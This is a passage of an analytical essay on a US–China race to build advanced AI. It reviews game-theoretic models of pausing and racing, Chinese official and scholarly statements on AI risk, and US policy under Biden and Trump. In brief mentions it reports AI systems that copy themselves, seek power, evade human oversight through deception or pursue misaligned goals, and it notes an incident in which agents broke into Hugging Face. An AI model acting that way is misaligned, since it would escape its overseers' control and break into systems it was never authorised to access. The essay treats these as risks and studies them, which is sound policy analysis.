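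However, even the cautious choice in the RAND model leads to AGI, so the model can show when two states might accept a slower pace but not whether either would give up AGI.

Roussel and colleagues describe their model as one of a moratorium, but it has the same problem. Each state either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes full precautions. If both pause, one of them still eventually wins, but safely. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning matters, how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible, and how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning.

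For two evenly matched states, a winner-take-all prize and low uncertainty, the paper's formulas show that a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does, partly because a state that pauses keeps some chance of winning safely. The range between these thresholds is the assurance game, which the paper calls the world of Trust. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less tempting when it may not bring victory. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper includes every formula, so readers can try less favorable numbers.

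In the model, the leader is more willing than the country behind to match a rival's pause. A leader with a 73 percent chance of winning a fair contest will match one once catastrophe is about 0.4 times as bad as winning is good, while the country behind will do so only once catastrophe is 2.8 times as bad. Alexander's imaginary supporter claims that China has the stronger incentive to pause because it is losing. Both can be right, because the incentives depend on whether the pause is expected to end. During a pause of the kind that Roussel and colleagues model, the competition continues and the leader will probably win it, so the country behind gains little. Under a halt that nobody expects to end, nobody wins, which suits the country behind very well. When Chinese officials speak favorably of restraint, it therefore matters whether they mean a pause or a lasting halt.

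Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the racers' own premises against them. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and also assume that states care most about survival. They then describe three dangers that the winner would have to get past:

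1. **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack before the project is complete.
2. **Loss of control.** A system able to overpower a superpower's military could also overpower the state that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control is hardest.
3. **Concentration of power.** Whoever controls the system at home would have unprecedented power there too, which a liberal democracy might not survive.

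Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, meaning that they prefer mutual restraint to racing and will race only if they think others will. States in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to racing, but each would race even if it expected the other to hold back. The game is therefore a trust dilemma only if building alone is worse than mutual restraint. All three dangers make building alone less attractive. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a reader who thinks the dangers are real but modest could accept most of their argument and still see a prisoner's dilemma. The third danger may also matter less to China's leaders, who might welcome more power at home.

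The choice to race also depends on how much a state expects to gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman say that if AI improved military power only gradually, other states could keep up and no one would gain a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges the idea of a decisive advantage, according to Roussel and colleagues. In the worked example, reducing the value of winning from 10 to 4 would lower the threshold from 9.1 percent to 3.8 percent. So officials who doubt that AI will transform military power have less reason to race, even if they are not especially afraid of AI.

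*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. It models the race as a choice of when to deploy and finds that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect a player's decision. It describes a "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse, where players rush to deploy even though they expect a loss once the risk is included.

The worked example gives a similar result when the rival is certain to build. The more hopeful models reach a different result because they allow for a rival that might refrain from building if it trusted the other side. Much therefore depends on whether each government thinks the other's AI program is unstoppable.

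Modelers also have to decide how bad defeat is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats being overpowered by a rival as no better than nuclear war or takeover by AI. It acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. If the model reflected that preference, losing a race would no longer be the worst outcome, so breaking an agreement would be somewhat more tempting in some cases, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low.

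### Leads, secrets and hostility

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. A team's score is its ability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The probability of disaster depends on the winner's level of safety. "Enmity" runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

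In the model, two teams at full enmity, with ability and safety counting equally, face a 50 percent chance of disaster if no team's ability is known. If everyone knows every team's ability, the chance rises to 67 percent, because two teams that can see they are close both skimp on safety. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero when abilities are unknown and to 42 percent when they are known. With five teams instead of two, at full enmity and with abilities unknown, the risk rises from 50 to 80 percent.

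The effect of information could complicate arms control, because inspections that reassured Beijing about an American halt might also show Beijing how close it was to catching up. But no team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues can decline to build. The model shows how hostility makes a race more dangerous once it is under way, but doesn't address whether a state would enter one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, adds the option of waiting until the technology is better understood. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Policies that keep a capable and hostile rival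 just behind might therefore increase the danger, while leaving it far behind might reduce it.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that making a technology safer can increase the risk of catastrophe when competitors are not yet using its riskiest versions. In the worked example, at p = 10 percent, two states that trusted each other enough would both hold, and there would be no risk of catastrophe. If safety research then cut p to 8 percent, each would do better by building, and the risk would rise to 8 percent. A government that funds AI safety research may be preparing to build, so the funding alone does not show that it thinks frontier AI should not exist.

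In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a deal in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The deal would not need an outside enforcer. When the rewards of coming first are high, though, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries. If China accepted such a deal, that would show that it found the terms good enough, but would be little evidence that it feared AI.

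### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

States can also sabotage the other side's project, an option the models above leave out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this possibility already restrains the leading AI powers. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers.

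To add this threat to the worked example, suppose that a state building alone faces a probability s of successful sabotage, which leaves it with −5. Even if AI is perfectly safe, the state's expected payoff is now 10 − 15s, which is negative once s passes two thirds. A sufficiently reliable threat would therefore make both states hold even if neither feared AI. Such a halt would be real restraint, but it would be evidence that data centers are vulnerable, not that leaders had come to see a shared danger.

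Katzke and Futerman start from a similar possibility but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think a state facing permanent defeat might judge that it could keep an attack limited, especially a cyber or conventional attack, which seems less likely to provoke full retaliation. They see this risk of war as a reason not to race, with three exceptions: rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, the project might stay secret, or rivals might believe they could still win. The third exception is relevant to China. If China is close enough to hope to catch up, as McGuire says, it has more reason to race and less to sabotage.

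Timing is another difficulty. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to happen before the dangerous system exists, based on intelligence that might be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites critics including MIRI's David Abecassis, who sets out changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. The same article warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. During such a crisis, a government might easily mistake sabotage of a data center for the start of a wider attack.

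### What the models cannot supply

The 9.1 percent threshold in the worked example comes entirely from setting the prize at 10 and the catastrophe at −100. Neither it nor the other thresholds measure anything about China or the United States. With those payoffs, the 10 percent risk of extinction that many experts give falls just inside the assurance game, but a slightly larger prize would put it in the prisoner's dilemma.

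The values of particular leaders also matter, and leaders may want things that no model of a state includes. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that an official who hoped superintelligence would cure aging might personally gain enormously from building it quickly. Roussel and colleagues note that American leaders also have to win elections every few years, which may matter more to them than the country's long-term interest. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and leave differing perceptions to future work. But in the worked example, a difference in perception was enough to turn a possible halt into a race.

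More elaborate models can show which assumptions matter, but they do not remove these uncertainties. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, works through a series of games and finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Whether it would depends on how large leaders think those risks are.

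Simulation games use human players instead of formulas. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, run over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements and repeatedly faced challenges in making them last. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game dramatically.

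This is useful evidence about the kinds of bargain people think of under pressure and how those bargains go wrong, but weak evidence about how often real governments would agree. The account relies on facilitators' observations rather than a controlled comparison, and participants may take AI risk more seriously than the officials they play. Players who give up a lead to prevent a catastrophe also don't have to answer to an army, a party or voters.

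## What Chinese leaders and official documents say about AI risk

Chinese officials have warned publicly about the dangers of AI for years, sometimes in strong terms. Xi has called for measures to prevent loss of control, and his government has said that the governance of AI bears on the fate of humanity. In the same speeches and documents, they call for faster development and do not ask China, the United States or anyone else to stop building frontier AI.

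These texts carry different weight. Decisions of the Communist Party's Central Committee and speeches by Xi, who leads both the Party and the state, set the direction. The five-year plan turns that direction into goals for the whole government. Ministries and technical committees fill in the details. A minister's signed article mostly shows how one agency understands its job.

Some of the key words are also hard to translate. 安全 means both safety, which is about accidents, and security, which is about enemies. The official translators of Xi's July 2026 speech chose "secure" in one sentence and "safe" in another. 可控, "controllable", is also ambiguous. In April 2025 Xi asked for AI hardware and software that were 自主可控, meaning under China's own control and independent of foreign suppliers. Later in the same remarks he asked for AI that was 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable), and only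 this second request relates to AI escaping its operators.

Even 失控, the usual term for loss of control, has no established definition in Chinese writing about AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University. The glossary says Chinese writers generally use the term as the opposite of control. An official who warns of 失控 could mean a system that resists its operators, or only one that they have failed to manage properly.

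### The main texts from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles addressed mainly to other governments. The official English version, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and says that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity". The Chinese version, 中国网信网's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), uses a slightly stronger phrase, 攸关全人类命运, which is closer to "bears on the fate of all humanity".

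The Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's politics. It calls on governments to keep terrorists and organized criminals from misusing AI, and asks major powers in particular to be prudent about military uses. But while it mentions the fate of humanity, it also gives development and security equal weight and claims an equal right to develop AI for every country. It objects to "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", a line quoted in IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The United States had tightened its chip export controls that same week.

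The most authoritative text is the decision that the Central Committee adopted in July 2024 at its third plenum, a meeting that usually sets long-term economic policy. It contains little about AI. In a passage on public safety, near sentences on food, medicines and biosecurity, the Committee says that China should establish a system for supervising AI safety. Elsewhere, it lists AI among the strategic industries that the state should promote. Tegmark wants governments to treat AGI like an unapproved drug, whereas the Committee treats AI as something already in use that regulators should watch.

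Xi gave his fullest domestic remarks on AI on April 25, 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials. An outside expert usually leads these sessions, and the topics can signal what the leadership considers important, according to CSIS's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调 坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (2025). The Politburo had held a session on AI in 2018. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) notes that no other science and technology topic has had two sessions.

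Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks never encountered before (前所未遇风险挑战). He wanted officials to speed up work on laws and ethical rules, and to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He said much more about development. He said China was still weak in basic theory and key technologies, and that officials should face the gap and redouble their efforts, especially on advanced chips and basic software. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research center, summarizes this as emphasizing the need to achieve superiority in AI.

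Xi's remarks here are better evidence than a speech to foreigners because he was instructing the people who carry out his policies. They come from a summary that the state news agency chose to publish, so he may have said more. In the published version, he treats China's lag as a problem to solve and does not suggest that Chinese laboratories might build something uncontrollable.

In July 2025 the government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. The plan calls for countries to assess AI risks promptly and work toward a common safety framework. Much of the rest covers computing infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for developing countries.

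The most alarming official language comes from a much less powerful body, TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards. It published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In the first version, the committee wrote that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, it made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and warned that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

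This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, so Chinese regulators know the idea and can discuss it openly. But the framework is guidance, not law, and it recommends measures such as testing, monitoring and making sure that people can intervene. The committee treats a possible catastrophe as a reason for careful engineering, as the *manageable risk* reading would predict.

The subject seems to have stayed on the CAC's agenda. On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity bureau, told a press conference that AI posed five main safety risks. *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news site 界面, includes "loss of control" and "agents" among its keywords.

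### AGI enters the Five-Year Plan

The draft of China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, went to the legislature on March 5, 2026. Under the draft, China would "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The draft also encourages work on AI agents, multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), embodied AI (which controls robots and other machines) and swarm intelligence.

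Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Politburo had used the Chinese term for AGI in a summary of an April 2023 meeting, but a five-year plan, unlike a meeting summary, guides the work of ministries and provinces.

Exploring paths to AGI is a modest goal, with no date and no chosen route. The final text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), puts most of its AI policy in a part about building a "digital China". That part's chapters cover the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, the use of digital technology throughout the economy, and a healthy and orderly environment for development. AGI is a small item in this large program, but a government that meant to forgo AGI would be unlikely to make exploring it a national goal.

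### Xi's speech in July 2026

The German broadcaster DW reported that Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in person for the first time on July 17, 2026 (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). The Chinese government published his address, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (习, 2026), in Chinese and English.

He first called for openness and growth, saying that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity", encourage open source and bring AI into every industry. He then turned to risk. He said that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity" and that governments needed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same paragraph, he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", an objection that export controls would provoke.

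Near the end, Xi mentioned loss of control directly. In the official English translation, he calls on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese original, he says that the more rapidly AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve these measures (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). The translation omits this link. Xi takes the speed of AI as given and wants safeguards to keep up with it, whereas supporters of a pause want to slow AI until the safeguards are ready.

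Xi made the same point when he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop fast and steadily. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence, but he asked how humans should get along with machines once they begin to think.

Xi's audience also matters when interpreting the speech. He was speaking to foreign governments, many from developing countries, and offered them 5,000 training places over five years, regional centers for applying AI and membership in a new World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Vaid describes the speech as part of an effort to challenge US dominance. A leader with that aim would want to sound responsible about risk while promising access to the technology, whatever he privately feared.

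### The state security minister's six risks

The most detailed recent account of AI's dangers comes from Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. His article appeared online on September 13, 2026, in a magazine managed by the CAC. The Chinese text in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) and the fuller summary in 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) give his six risks in this order:

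1. **Political security.** "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumors and turn people against each other. Chen writes that this directly threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. **Cyberattacks.** Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI finds and exploits software flaws on an industrial scale.
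3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect Chinese data, and Chinese users paste sensitive material into foreign AI products. Chen also mentions open-source AI agents, popular in early 2026 under the nickname "lobster" (龙虾), whose access to a user's device outsiders could take over.
4. **Technological monopoly.** "Relevant countries" use blacklists, export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back, in the name of national security.
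5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms can amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law cannot keep up.
6. **War.** Whoever has better algorithms for sensing, judging and striking will have the initiative on the battlefield. Chen cites the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

The list does not include loss of control. The third item comes closest because it covers agents, but the danger it describes is a person hijacking them. The omission is striking because the article appeared about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chen might have left the incident out because his ministry deals with foreign enemies, not laboratory safety, or because he wrote the article before the details were public.

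*中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境*, in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报, reads the fourth risk as criticism of the United States, though Chen does not name it there. This risk comes from being denied AI rather than from AI itself, and the natural response is to build more at home. Chen recommends doing so, with more research on chips, development software and the basic principles of AI. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he also wants stronger security reviews, a national platform for monitoring AI risks, and faster progress on laws covering AI research and use.

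Chen opens the article by describing AI as a new arena for rivalry among major powers. He calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" (English translation by Cowhig, 2026). A baseline (底线) is a limit that development must not cross, so Chen accepts that some things are off limits. But he presents security as a way to support the development of AI.

Chen had made similar points before. In September 2025 he wrote that foreign suppression of China's cyber industry was the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity, according to Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*. In April 2026 he wrote in the Party journal Qiushi that technological competition between major powers had reached the stage of "close-quarters combat" (Chen (2026), in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*). He also wrote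 that the war with Iran had shown AI's enormous influence on warfare, and even on human civilization. Chen fits the *danger in the rival's hands* reading better than any other official author here.

The article is probably not a reply to American calls for a slowdown, although it went online the day after Amodei's essay. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no mention of those calls in it and no sign of coordinated timing. 經濟通 reports that the article also ran in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026, which suggests that Chen finished it earlier.

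### What Beijing asks the United States to do

Different authors stress different dangers, as a comparison of four of the texts shows.

| Text | Political security | Misuse | Loss of control | Being shut out of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Foreign manipulation of opinion | Terrorists and organized crime | Wants AI to be more controllable | Opposes "exclusive groups" |
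| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Not named | Not named | Wants AI to be "controllable" | Wants self-reliance in chips and software |
| Xi at WAIC, July 2026 | Not named | Named in general terms | Named directly | Opposes "overstretching" national security |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | First on the list | Cyberattacks and espionage | Not listed | Fourth on the list |

Every row of the table includes a concern about being shut out of technology. These Chinese authors publicly ask Washington to sell chips, open its AI models and share discoveries, although the game models suggest that each government would like its rival to stop building. Chen counts foreign companies' closed models as part of the problem. MIRI's draft agreement would ban some of the research he wants countries to share.

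This doesn't prove that Beijing would be unhappy if American companies stopped. Asking them to stop would invite the reply that Chinese companies should stop too, and it would weaken Beijing's argument that every country has a right to AI. While China is behind, it also gains from American research and models, which its companies can learn from or distill. If Chinese companies led the field, Beijing would have less to lose by asking.

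Public texts would also look much the same if Chinese leaders were more frightened than they admit. Officials who feared that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of its AI would have little reason to say so, since that could alarm investors and encourage Washington to tighten its controls on China. So the texts are good evidence of what Beijing wants others to believe and what it wants its officials to work on, but weaker evidence of what it privately fears.

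### Does Beijing expect AGI?

Chinese leaders may not believe that superintelligence will exist, in which case they have no reason to fear it or race for it. The usual question of whether they would hold back once they saw the danger only applies if they expect superintelligence.

This is hard to settle because 通用人工智能, the term translated as AGI, can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that exists now. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (苏 and 贾, 2025), by two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, refers to important breakthroughs in 通用人工智能 "represented by large language models". In that sense of the term, a plan to explore paths to AGI might mean little more than a plan to improve chatbots. But the word "paths" suggests something still some way off, and the Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from agents and multimodal AI.

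Some analysts believe that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research organization, published an argument of this kind in 2025. Researchers at CSET have argued that outsiders miss the effort because they look only for larger language models, while China is also pursuing AGI by other routes, including embodied AI. Tsinghua AIIG's *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）*, a draft report from a Chinese governance institute, gives this some support by saying that many see embodied AI as the ultimate form of AI. If that view is right, a national robotics program could also be an AGI program, though it could equally be industrial policy for a country with a large manufacturing sector.

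Contributors to a debate in the newsletter ChinaTalk, and researchers at Brookings in 2026, have argued instead that Chinese policymakers mainly want to put AI to use and do not expect AGI soon. Their best evidence is the government's largest AI policy, the "AI Plus" initiative of 2025. Cowhig describes it as a strategy for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its aims include intelligent cars, teaching aids, medical diagnosis and disaster response, which China could pursue without expecting AGI.

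Chinese engineers sometimes also describe the competition in these terms. Wu Jiangxing, a cybersecurity specialist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in January 2026 that AI competition was a marathon with a blurred finish line. He said the winner would be whoever spread AI through the economy most efficiently, not whoever made the breakthrough. The Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, reported the speech in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (马, 2026).

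Wu values safety because people will not use AI they do not trust. Power companies and banks need to know what happens when AI makes a mistake, and regulators need ways to measure the danger. This reason is sincere and can justify expensive precautions, but it does not support a halt, because the precautions are meant to get AI into more places.

In mid-2026, strong Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some analysts to reconsider their views. A government whose companies are close to the frontier has more reason to consider where frontier AI is leading, and scholars near the Chinese government were already doing so. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026), a collection CISS published in June, included an essay by Lu Chuanying comparing the Chinese and American paths to AGI. A month later, Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), a report on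 risk and ethics "in the age of superintelligence" for a WAIC forum.

We can't infer much about what the leadership expects from either the models or the reports. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long said that AGI is his company's goal, but he does not make policy. University researchers may write about superintelligence because foreigners do. Based on the public evidence, the deployment view better explains most of what the Chinese government says. The Five-Year Plan suggests that the government is also keeping the other possibility open, which would be sensible if officials don't know what to expect.

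If Beijing does not expect superintelligence, it is not racing to build it, and the popular American argument that any US pause would hand China a decisive victory is exaggerated, at least for now. Warnings that superintelligence will kill everyone would also fail to persuade Beijing, because its leaders would first have to accept that superintelligence is coming.

Warning Chinese leaders about superintelligence could backfire. The argument for mutual restraint depends on leaders believing both that superintelligence is possible and that nobody could control it. A leader who believed only the first claim would have a new reason to race. Unofficial American visitors who want to warn Beijing cannot ensure that its leaders accept both.

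Doubt about superintelligence would also affect what China might sign. If its leaders thought superintelligence was a fantasy, they would think they were giving up nothing by promising never to build it. But an enforceable agreement, like MIRI's draft, would restrict ordinary AI too. A government committed to AI Plus would face those limits immediately, in exchange for protection from something it did not expect to happen.

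### Scientists and advisers who warn of extreme risk

Some prominent people in China think advanced AI could be catastrophic. They include Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Others are Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and Yi Zeng, who works on AI ethics and brain-inspired AI. A fourth is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who heads the Tsinghua institute that wrote the draft report on global AI governance and has chaired a national expert committee on the subject.

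Yao and Zhang helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The group had met five times by April 2026, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an account from Zhang's institute, 清华大学智能产业研究院. At the Beijing meeting in 2024, participants proposed red lines for all AI systems, including copying themselves without human approval and seeking power.

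Yao, Zhang and Xue also helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science which warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. In 2025 Yao and Zhang signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence. This is the clearest case of eminent Chinese scientists saying that nobody should build a particular kind of AI for now, and none of the official texts goes that far.

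In the group's latest statement, issued after the London meeting, participants warned that people with limited technical skill and no state backing might have some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. They asked governments to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and the spread of biological misuse. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), by security scholars at CISS, similarly looks at the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks.

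Both governments can cooperate against terrorists without accusing each other of anything or admitting that their own laboratories might lose control of AI. This cooperation could be valuable, but it would mean keeping powerful AI from terrorists while both countries continued to build it.

Other Chinese scholars reject the comparison with nuclear technology on which many proposals for a halt depend. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, argues that the comparison overlooks how differently the two technologies work and spread. It also argues that treating China and the United States like the Cold War superpowers leaves out everyone else. Su and Jia still want countries to cooperate on AI safety. But an agreement like the one MIRI proposes, modeled on nuclear inspections and run at first by Washington and Beijing alone, would seem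 to have both flaws.

The people who warn of extreme risk have standing, but how much they influence policy is uncertain. Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his teaching and research, and the committee that Xue chaired drew up China's first national principles for AI governance in 2019. Official language about loss of control spread from a technical committee in 2024 to a speech by Xi in 2026, as one would expect if officials had been listening to such people. But the spread could equally be a response to foreign debates, to the incidents of 2026, or to AI agents becoming harder to supervise.

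There are also signs that official concern about extreme risk has limits. The expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist from Xi'an Jiaotong University who is not well known for speaking about extreme risk. The Tsinghua institute's draft report covers the distinction between existential and ordinary risks in one line of a table, along with a remark that experts will not agree on definitions soon. Officials have adopted the scientists' worry about control but left out the call for a ban that Yao and Zhang signed.

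## What the US government says about AI risk and about China

Officials under both Biden and Trump have said that the United States must lead the world in AI. The way they talk about the dangers of American AI changed more when Trump took office in January 2025. Biden's White House wrote rules on the premise that an American company might build AI it could not control. Trump and his senior officials talk mostly about what would happen if China got ahead, although some of their agencies still study the risk of losing control of AI.

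### Biden's orders

In October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models, those using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not ban training such models. MIRI's draft agreement would make training illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the order's reporting threshold.

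The order's definition of a dangerous model covers three abilities. The first two are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and carrying out powerful cyberattacks. The third is "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which is loss of control. The definition applied mainly to American companies' models.

A year later, Biden signed a national security memorandum that addressed both the same concern and the rivalry with China. He told the US AI Safety Institute to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and told the intelligence agencies to protect the American AI industry from foreign spies. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about nuclear weapons. Biden's officials therefore thought American systems could endanger Americans, which is part of the *shared danger*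 reading. They responded with reports, tests and limits on particular uses, which are the remedies of the *manageable risk* reading.

### What replaced them

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to foreign leaders at a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, saying that the future of AI would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety." He also warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and cautioned against buying cheap technology from them. So Vance thought AI could be dangerous, at least when such governments had it. The United States declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed.

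In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The main strategy document, *America's AI Action Plan*, followed in July. In its introduction, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his then AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio compare the AI competition to the space race and say that the United States and its allies must win it. Most of the plan is about removing regulations, building data centers and selling American AI abroad, and nothing in it would limit how capable American models may become.

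Two orders late in 2025 continued in this direction. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, such as California's, in court. He also asked Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them, as Lautier recounts in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Lautier concludes that Trump accepts only guardrails that have not yet been written.

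The administration has also promoted this policy abroad. In August 2026 it secured agreement from every G20 country, including China and Russia, to the non-binding Carolina Principles, according to Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), an article on a conservative site that supports the policy. Governments that follow the principles will avoid creating new AI regulators and will make new rules only for harms that are both novel and demonstrated. Nobody can demonstrate the harm of a superintelligence that does not yet exist, so a government that took this test literally could not limit one in advance. Washington and Beijing have thus both endorsed a position against early restraint of AI.

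### Fears about AI itself and fears about Chinese AI

The Action Plan also warns of risks that Trump's speeches tend to leave out. It says the most powerful models may soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it assigns CAISI to test for them. It calls for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, describes this as a problem for military use, and calls for research on how to understand and control such systems.

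Biological weapons are the danger Trump himself has been most willing to discuss. At the United Nations in September 2025, he proposed an international effort to enforce the ban on them, using an AI system to help verify compliance.

In the US, as in China, the most alarming official language about AI risk comes from a technical body, in this case CAISI. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents, and one problem it described was agents that pursue misaligned objectives even when nobody has attacked them.

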